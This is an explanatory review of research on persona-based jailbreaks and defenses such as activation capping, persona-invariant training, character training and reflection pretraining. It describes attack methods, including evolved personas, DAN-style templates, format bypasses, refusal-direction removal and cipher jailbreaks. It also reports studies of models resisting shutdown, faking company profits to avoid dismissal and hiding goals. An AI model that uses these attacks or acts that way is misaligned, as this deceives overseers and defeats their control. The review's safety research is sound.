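Lu and colleagues mapped how internal activity differs from one character to another in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of a language model, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, including one about people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 replies per role. A second model judged how fully each reply took on the role, and the researchers discarded replies that didn't take it on. For each role, they then averaged the activity at a middle layer over all the tokens in the remaining replies to get a typical pattern.

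Next, they looked for the directions along which these patterns varied most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. It ordered the roles nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

They also recorded the activity while the models answered the same questions without playing a role. On a scale where the two most extreme roles in each direction are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the main direction and at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the main direction as a measure of similarity to the Assistant. For later experiments, they used a similar direction that is simpler to calculate, which they call the Assistant axis. It is the average activity of the default Assistant minus the average activity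 over all the roles.

Changing a model's activity along this axis changed how it played a role. When told to play an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma model's replies through its pretrained version and found nearly identical main directions. This shows that the pretrained model represented the characters differently, but not that it would have written the same replies. They got stronger evidence by taking the axis from two post-trained models and using it to steer the pretrained versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants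 and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters already represented in the pretrained model, as the persona selection model would predict.

### Limiting drift along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm by giving the models a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But a distant character was not necessarily harmful. A demon gave harmful answers more often than an angel, though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

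Their defense, activation capping, stops the activity from moving too far from the Assistant end. At a given layer, it replaces the activity *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activity points along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If the activity measures 2, the formula adds 3 along the axis. If it measures 7, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the Assistant's average value and capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

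They tested this on persona prompts from Shah and colleagues' project. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the work. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same tests to choose which layers to cap and how tightly.

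If capping reduced the uncapped success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% by 60%, 26% to 35% of attempts would still succeed. An attacker trying such prompts one after another would need three or four on average, instead of one or two. That is little extra effort, and an attacker who revised the prompts against a capped model might need even less.

Capping doesn't change the model's weights, so all the model's characters remain. It makes a prompt less likely to call one up, but only while the software applies it. Anyone running an open model could turn it off.

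One conversation suggests that a capped model can still play a role. The prompt told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Without capping, Qwen gave unethical advice until a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back toward the Assistant. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs. With capping, it accepted the role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. Capping was less disruptive here than some edits that restore refusal, which also made models refuse many harmless requests.

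Capping may still make models worse at writing fiction. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, along with emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature. Capping depends on how far the model has moved from the Assistant, not on whether the character is harmful, so it would restrain a novelist's harmless characters as much as harmful ones. None of the four ability tests involved writing fiction, so the size of any loss is unknown.

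### Training a model to disregard the persona

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from the idea that a persona may change how a model speaks but shouldn't change whether it answers a harmful request. Their method, persona-invariant alignment, pits an attacker that searches for personas against a defender that learns to resist them.

The attacker evolves persona descriptions much as Zhang and colleagues did, but uses a different rule to select which ones to develop. A persona gets credit for its own successes and for those of its descendants, reduced by a fifth for each generation between them. Rarely used personas get a bonus to keep the search from settling too early on one type. Against Qwen2.5 7B, average success approached 90% within ten generations, while the older method needed more than 25.

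Li and colleagues then trained the defender on 100 of the most effective personas, each shorter than 120 tokens. The training had three parts:

- In the first, they paired safe answers with the harmful answers the attacks had obtained, and trained the model to prefer the safe ones. They also included pairs without a persona.
- In the second, they trained it on 15,000 ordinary and harmless requests, a third of them answered in a random persona. This was to keep the model from learning that any persona signals harm.
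- In the third, they penalized the model when its output with a persona differed from its output without one.

The penalty is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To simplify, suppose the model can only refuse or comply. Without a persona it refuses 99% of the time, and with one it refuses 10% of the time. The penalty is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.2

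If training raises refusals with the persona to 98%, the penalty falls to about 0.003. The output without a persona is a fixed target, so training can't lower the penalty by making the model refuse less often in both cases.

After training, the attacker can search again against the new model. For the main test, however, Li and colleagues used personas based on personality types, which they had evolved against a different model, Qwen3-Max. These are the averages over seven sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones, along with scores from CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark:

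| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with a persona | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| Role-play: consistency of character | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Role-play: conversational ability | 3.65 | 3.63 | 3.46 | 3.43 |
| Role-play: attractiveness | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.86 | 2.82 |

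Harmful answers fell sharply and role-play quality hardly changed. The more obvious drawback was that refusals of harmless requests rose by about four to five percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on persona attacks and safe answers. When Li and colleagues left out the penalty for inconsistency, harmful answers still fell to 9.9% on Qwen and 7.2% on Llama. The penalty therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 54.7 points gained on Qwen and 2 of the 25 on Llama.

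The defense also worked against personas the models hadn't trained on. But nobody had evolved the test personas against the retrained models, so the results don't show how much harder it would be to find new personas that work. That search would take little compute, since the original took about five hours on four consumer graphics cards.

The method targets the link between the model's character and its compliance. In terms of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, it is meant to make the persona text useless as evidence about whether the model will comply. The retrained Qwen still gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the jailbreak prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, down from 45.8%.

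### Giving the Assistant a stronger character

Developers can also try to make the default character harder to displace. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published an open version of character training, a process that AI companies use but don't fully disclose. They gave 11 characters to each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. One character was sarcastic, another was loving, and another was a saboteur who hid malice in helpful-sounding advice.

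Character training has three stages. First, someone writes a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. In the second stage, distillation, a larger model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the smaller model being trained answers the same prompts without it. Training then moves the smaller model toward the larger model's answers and away from its own. In the third stage, introspection, the smaller model writes 10,000 descriptions of itself and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Further training on this text teaches it details of the character that the constitution left out.

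Maiya and colleagues tested whether the characters were more than an act by adding eight instructions to 500 prompts, telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier to identify the character from each reply. Models given their character only through a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary Assistant. Activation steering preserved the character well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Full character training did best on average across the models.

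In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model took over when the user asked for more. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, shows how recognizable the character was:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

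The earlier answer was evidence that a different character was speaking, but the model usually still answered as its trained character. This suggests that character training made that character more likely from the start. We can infer little from this about the model's other characters, which may all still be available.

Neither test used a harmful role-play prompt. The prompts in the first told the models to be their real selves, whereas a jailbreak tells the model to be someone else. After training, the new character was arguably the model's real self, so staying in character was a way of obeying. The classifier could also have relied on style, which can survive while values change. For example, a sarcastic assistant might stay sarcastic while explaining how to commit fraud.

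The saboteur shows a risk of open models: someone with access to the weights can use the process that strengthens a kind character to install a malicious one. The saboteur lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because the character's constitution called for subtly misleading answers. Maiya and colleagues say the other characters they tested had little or no effect on ability. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47% with each of the two benevolent characters, while its score on another test rose by more than ten points.

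The researchers didn't test how well the trained models wrote fiction or played other roles. The persistence they were aiming for could make the models less useful to writers. For example, an assistant that stays poetic when a user asks it to stop may also be worse at voicing a blunt detective.

### One speaker throughout the corpus

Both of these training methods start with a finished model. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues introduced the desired character much earlier, by adding moral reflections to pretraining documents. They used a classifier to score about 500 million documents for harmfulness, then selected all those rated harmful and an equal amount of benign text, so that the character wouldn't appear only beside harmful material. A language model given a constitution wrote a reflection for each selected document. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and software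 inserted each one at a random point in its document, with a special marker before it to indicate that the assistant was speaking.

The software blocked the later text in the document from drawing on the reflection, so the model still learned to predict the original authors, including those who wrote harmful text. It also learned to predict one consistent commentator across 51 million documents. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in the commentator's voice to connect this character to the Assistant, a step that Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

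The method adds a character to those the model can play and makes it the likely speaker whenever the assistant's turn begins, but it doesn't remove any of the others. One comparison model came closer to removing characters, because it didn't learn from documents rated harmful. Every version with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than this model did. This result doesn't rule out filtering as a way to remove characters, since nobody measured how much harmful text the classifier had missed.

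Minder and colleagues tested role-play prompts by combining 16 well-known templates, including DAN and developer mode, with 100 harmful requests. They counted an attempt as successful if any of five replies was harmful. Averaged over all five versions of the model, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Two of those versions had no reflections, so the low rate can't be attributed to the reflections. The safety examples in post-training may have been enough to prevent harmful replies, since some came from a collection of jailbreaks. Models of this size may also have trouble following such elaborate prompts.

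PAIR, which uses role-play as one of its starting strategies, succeeded 45% of the time. Old role-play texts failed but newly written prompts worked, as was also the case with much larger commercial models.

Across all eight jailbreak tests, the version trained on the reflections twice had an average success rate of 39% when post-training used ordinary answers and 12% when it used answers in the commentator's voice. In smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, post-training alone made a large difference. Their rates were 35.1% to 43.7% with ordinary answers and 13.9% to 19.4% with answers in the commentator's voice, and both ranges include the models that were never trained on reflections.

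This resistance was also easy to undo. Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the models' weights. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and replaced the usual chat format with a plain dialogue that opened with five harmless questions and answers. Either change destroyed the jailbreak resistance of every version, while the values the models had learned from the start of pretraining mostly survived. The plain dialogue is an especially easy attack for anyone who controls the exact text a model reads, as users of open models do. Its success shows that post-training had not removed the ability to give harmful answers.

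Training on harmless data could have a similar effect. Training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching raised the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the share back to about 2%.

The models with reflections refused harmless requests about as often as the others and had broadly similar general abilities. Minder and colleagues did not test the models on fiction. The method should preserve much of a model's range, since the novels and arguments in the corpus are still by their original authors, but a character that comments on the morality of everything it reads could be an intrusive narrator.

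### The cost to legitimate role-play

How much these attempts harm the model's fiction may depend on whether a user asks it to play a character or to write about one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Gemma 3 4B using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate patterns called features. They recorded which features were active when the model answered as the Assistant, when it played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story.

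At three increasingly deep layers of the network, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the studied features with the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. The roles also kept features associated with the Assistant's identity and traits, which the story characters lacked at the two deeper layers. This suggests that a model playing a role is still partly the Assistant, which may be why the capped Qwen could accept the role of an information broker and still refuse to help with crimes. The four roles were harmless, though, and a villain might keep less of the Assistant.

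Danilov and colleagues also found features that could restore the full Assistant character. When they amplified these features, the model stopped role-playing and described how it would play the part, or commented on a story it was supposed to write. A defense that steers the model too strongly toward the Assistant could spoil fiction in the same way, even if the model never refuses.

Li and colleagues' role-play scores are the only direct before-and-after measurement in these four projects, but they could easily miss a loss that matters to writers. Yi and colleagues found that models lost the most points on traits such as manipulation, deceit and cruelty. Villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals they collected before they balanced their test. If CharacterEval has a similar share, a model could lose a full point on every villain and its average would fall by less than 0.03.

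Yi and colleagues also report that heavily safety-trained models played villains particularly badly, and that a model's rank among general chatbots poorly predicted how well it played them. But they compared finished products from different companies, which differ in much more than safety training. Running their test on one model before and after each of these defenses would directly measure how much the defense reduces the model's ability to play villains.

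## What a cheap prompt shows about suppression

If one sentence can bring out a harmful character, it is tempting to conclude that training only lightly suppressed it. That conclusion depends on four claims:

- The model can still produce the behavior.
- The behavior comes from a character that the prompt made more probable.
- The cost of the prompt reflects how much evidence the model needed before that character took over.
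- The amount of evidence reflects how improbable training had made the character.

A successful prompt proves only that the model can still produce the behavior. A failed search proves much less, because another search may succeed. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI's search found none. Results showing that a behavior is easy to elicit are therefore easier to interpret than results suggesting that it is hard. The least effort known to work is an upper limit on the effort needed, and a better prompt can only lower that limit.

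### The case for reading cost as depth

By Bayes' rule, if two characters are equally easy to recognize from their own words, the one that takes more text to bring out must have started with a lower probability. A tester can't work out that starting probability from a single prompt length, because the length needed also depends on how strongly each sentence points to the character. But the tester can estimate both by measuring the character's probability at several prompt lengths and fitting a formula like the one from Bigelow and colleagues.

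Bigelow and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B with characters that should be less rare, such as someone interested in science or music. For some of these, the probability rose more sharply or leveled off sooner, as we'd expect if rarer characters take more prompting to call up.

However, they found similar curves for a task that involved no character. The model labeled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after the researchers had swapped the labels' meanings. Developers presumably don't train models to resist swapped labels, so a behavior can take many examples to bring out even if nobody has suppressed it. A better measure of suppression is how much more prompting the finished model needs than the pretrained one. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the pretrained Llama 2 gave bad replies after one sentence and the chat version took about three, though the two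 prompts had different formats.

Another way to check the argument is to make a character more probable and see whether the same prompts work more often. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, and a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each character's answers.

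They then sent 100 harmful requests with prompts designed to suit each character. The prompts encouraged the character's attitude without using the usual role-play phrases or telling the model to bypass its rules. A reply counted as a success only if it gave usable harmful help:

| Character | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 14B, before | Qwen2.5 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
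| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The prompts were the same before and after training, so the training must have caused the change. The evil models also scored nearly the same as before on a general knowledge test, so the training had not simply damaged them.

Training could instead have weakened refusals in general, as harmless chemistry lessons did in Minder and colleagues' models. A second version of the experiment makes this explanation less likely. Su and colleagues trained models to show a character only after a trigger phrase, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 without. The matching prompts succeeded 44% to 95% of the time with the trigger, but the models still refused 92% to 97% of the time without it.

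The study supports the idea that more probable characters are easier to call up with a prompt. It is weaker evidence about suppression, because Su and colleagues trained characters into the models, and safety training may not be the reverse of that process. They didn't vary prompt length, so they can't say how much shorter a sufficient prompt became. They also paired each model with prompts for its own character, so they can't say how much the match mattered.

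Successful prompts were associated with more activity along an internal direction for evil. But they were compared with plain requests that had failed, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The hallucinating models also gave harmful help about as often as the evil ones, although making things up isn't a malicious trait, so a harmful answer seems to be poor evidence of which character gave it.

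### Other reasons a prompt might work

A model prompted to play a harmful character may just be acting, with its own values unchanged. If so, the harmful behavior should stop when the user ends the role-play and shouldn't spread to unrelated subjects, whereas a change in the model's character should persist after the role-play and show up in other subjects. Maiya and colleagues found that models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to the Assistant when told to drop the role, which fits acting better.

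Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a similar difference in factual beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Darwin, who would have believed things now known to be false. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true.

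Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. Even training the model on 300 in-character answers moved the scores of the character's false beliefs only 5% of the way from the typical score for a false statement to the typical score for a true one. When challenged, the trained model defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behavior had made it behave badly more generally. Its score for false statements about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28. It defended false statements 56% of the time and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time. Yet it gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, so a model can change a lot internally while its ordinary conversation changes little.

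This is good evidence that a role prompt can produce a convincing performance without changing what the model treats as true. It doesn't show whether the prompt changes the model's values, since a model could adopt a poisoner's indifference to suffering without treating the science of Darwin's day as true. The probe may also measure something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The model also represented the character's views internally, because the probe's scores separated falsehoods the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected.

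A simpler test is to ask the model what it is. In Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant axis, Llama 3.3 70B still said it was a language model when asked directly while playing an engineer. It denied being one after the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant. The wording of the prompt is a less useful clue. Yi and colleagues found that models portrayed villains about equally well when told to be the character (2.61) and when told to play the role (2.60).

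Whether the model was acting matters for the argument about suppression. If it was, a prompt that takes little effort to write shows that the model follows instructions readily, but not how strongly training suppressed the villain. The distinction makes no difference to someone seeking dangerous instructions, since correct instructions are just as usable either way.

The model may also have misclassified the request as harmless. In that case the Assistant's values haven't changed, and it would refuse if the user's aim were clear. A tester can check this by keeping the assigned role but removing the innocent purpose. If the harmful answers stop, the innocent purpose probably made the prompt work.

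Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes harm. According to *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a prompt could suppress refusal while the model still recognizes the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the model simply misreads the request, since models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, though much less clearly by the start of the answer. *HARC* also measures the model during its reply. If the Assistant had been deceived, the model shouldn't represent its own answer as harmful while writing it.

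A filter that recognizes particular texts can make a character harder to call up with a prompt without changing the character. GPT-3.5 showed signs of such a filter in November 2023, when it refused even simple sums inside old jailbreak texts but answered more questions after light rewording. In such a case, the reworded prompt may have avoided the filter without bringing back a character. To check, a developer can switch off any separate filter and test the model alone.

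Marks and colleagues offer another explanation for attacks that use strings of near-gibberish, which software finds by trial and error. They suspect that such a string disrupts the simulation, much as an author can change a character's behavior by getting the character drunk, rather than serving as evidence of a more compliant Assistant. The string makes the reply open with agreement, and the model then continues to match. Such a string can be very short, but its length doesn't measure how deeply training suppressed a character. Rewording the prompt should again reveal the difference, since only a description of a character has a meaning that a paraphrase can preserve.

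*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* strengthened refusal in Falcon-Mamba and found that role-play still worked more often than fictional framing or dictating the opening of the reply, an attack that succeeded only 5.0% of the time. This suggests that a persona does more than weaken refusal. Strengthening refusal further stopped the model from drifting back into character but also made its text degenerate.

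### How much of a character comes back

A full character would have stable values and the ability to act on them. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers measured how much of a model's ability remains after a jailbreak. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen hid the question or the answer in a cipher, and the other nine used methods such as role-play, injected instructions and optimized strings.

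The researchers applied each jailbreak to questions from five benchmarks covering biology and scientific reasoning. They phrased the questions in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark, as a determined attacker would. These are the averages over the five benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
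| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The more complex ciphers reduced accuracy especially in weaker models, which often couldn't decode them. Accuracy losses from role-play and injected instructions were much smaller in Sonnet 4 than in Haiku 4.5, and stayed below 10% in the more capable models. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72 among the nine that didn't use ciphers. A short role-play prompt may therefore preserve more of a model's ability than a long one.

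These results suggest that a character called up in a capable model could use most of the model's knowledge. But the questions were all harmless ones that the Assistant would have answered anyway, so a model could score well without changing character. The study shows that the text of a jailbreak doesn't have to make a strong model's answers worse, but it didn't test whether a villain would use the model's knowledge to help someone do harm.

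The jailbreaks reduced performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, the researchers applied nine of them to a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, working on open-ended biology tasks with tools and other agents. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the single questions. Some of the loss was specific to the setup, since five of the nine jailbreaks required the agent to keep working in a cipher. But the other four also caused double-digit losses, and one that relied on a long run of examples reduced the score by 75.6%.

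The evidence on character is less impressive than the evidence on ability, since Yi and colleagues found that models portray deceit and manipulation especially badly. A model can therefore keep most of its knowledge and still play a schemer unconvincingly. This matters little if a user only wants one harmful answer, but it could matter a lot if the character has to hide its plans.

### From harmful answers to resisting shutdown

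A model can give a harmful answer in a single reply, but a character that resists correction or shutdown has to hold on to a goal over many steps and act on it, perhaps while hiding it. Post-training also gives models a lot of practice at refusing harmful requests, but an agent can resist shutdown without anyone making such a request. How easily a prompt gets a harmful answer may therefore be a poor guide to how easily it can call up a character that resists control.

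Marks and colleagues brought out a goal of this kind with very little text. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and began its private reasoning for it with a line about not revealing a secret goal. The model chose paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover, as the goal and reasoned about how to keep it hidden. It then gave the user a harmless answer.

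Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. They think the model drew on stories in its pretraining data to produce a plausible secret for an AI character. They also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes produce statements about wanting to take over the world and make paperclips. If later training makes such statements rarer but one line can still bring them out, the training seems to have made the character less likely to appear without removing it.

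But the line had already established a secret goal, so the model only had to decide what it was. A novelist given the same opening might well have written about paperclips too. The example is a single completion with no success rate, and the model had no opportunity to act on the goal. The method also requires controlling the start of the model's reasoning, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't do. The example shows that the model can readily write a character with a hidden goal, but not that the character would resist anyone.

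Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a much larger scale in *Survive at All Costs*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model plays an AI with a particular job and faces a threat such as replacement by a better system. It must choose between accepting the threat and saving itself by doing something harmful. They prompted the model to write two sets of thoughts, one to show the user and one to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 92.7% of its hidden thoughts but only 0.9% of its public ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 2.9% and 1.5%, and it refused to choose in another 32.3% of cases.

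The hidden thoughts are not good evidence of the models' real preferences, because asking for thoughts to conceal suggests a character with something to hide, much as the opening line did for Claude Opus 4. One version of Qwen3 even did the reverse, choosing harm in 25.3% of its public thoughts and 1.3% of its hidden ones. The researchers also checked the reasoning that some models write before answering. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose harm in its hidden thoughts, it favored the same choice in its reasoning only 35.5% of the time.

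In a separate experiment, four models could take actions as managers of a company's accounts. Each had been told that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal. All four reported the figures correctly in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, each had faked a profit in two to four of its five runs, and they sometimes overwrote the original data. They did this while playing ordinary financial managers, not villains. However, the profitable years had no loss to hide, so the comparison can't show whether the models were responding to the threat of dismissal or just to the losses.

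A short instruction can also change how often models endorse avoiding shutdown. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on 76 written scenarios about behavior such as avoiding shutdown, deceiving overseers and copying themselves. One prompt ending encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, while another required it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions proposed or endorsed the unwanted behavior 81.7% of the time with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. For its pretrained version, the rates were 60.0% and 25.4%, respectively.

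The finished model was easier to push than the pretrained one, both toward resisting control and away from it. If post-training had mainly suppressed a character that resists control, the finished model should have been harder to push toward resistance. The most likely explanation is that post-training had made the model better at following instructions, including a user's instructions to resist shutdown. Hoscilowicz didn't test the scenarios without either ending, so we don't know what the models would have done by default. The test also scored written replies, so it didn't measure whether an agent would actually keep running.

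None of these studies gave an agent a harmful role and then tried to shut it down. The closest evidence comes from tests that send real shutdown requests but use no role-play. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents' work and had seven recent models respond. The models could check a digital signature to verify whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers and 3.6% on command-line tasks.

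The reasons the agents gave sounded like those of an overcautious or overcommitted Assistant and had little in common with a villain's motives. In 38.6% of the noncompliant responses on the command-line tasks, the agent called the request suspicious, and in 22.0% it put the task first. In other cases, the agents said they had nearly finished. These explanations may not be the true causes, and some agents carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine.

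Resistance was far more common without the signature check. Claude Fable 5 failed to comply with 23.0% of requests on the command-line tasks, compared with none when the check was in place. But when Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in the data that agents were reading, Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable distrust of a message that anyone could have written.

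Clearer instructions can have a large effect too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models could avoid shutdown and keep answering questions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. So an agent may resist shutdown because it gives too much weight to its task, even if no prompt has called up a harmful character.
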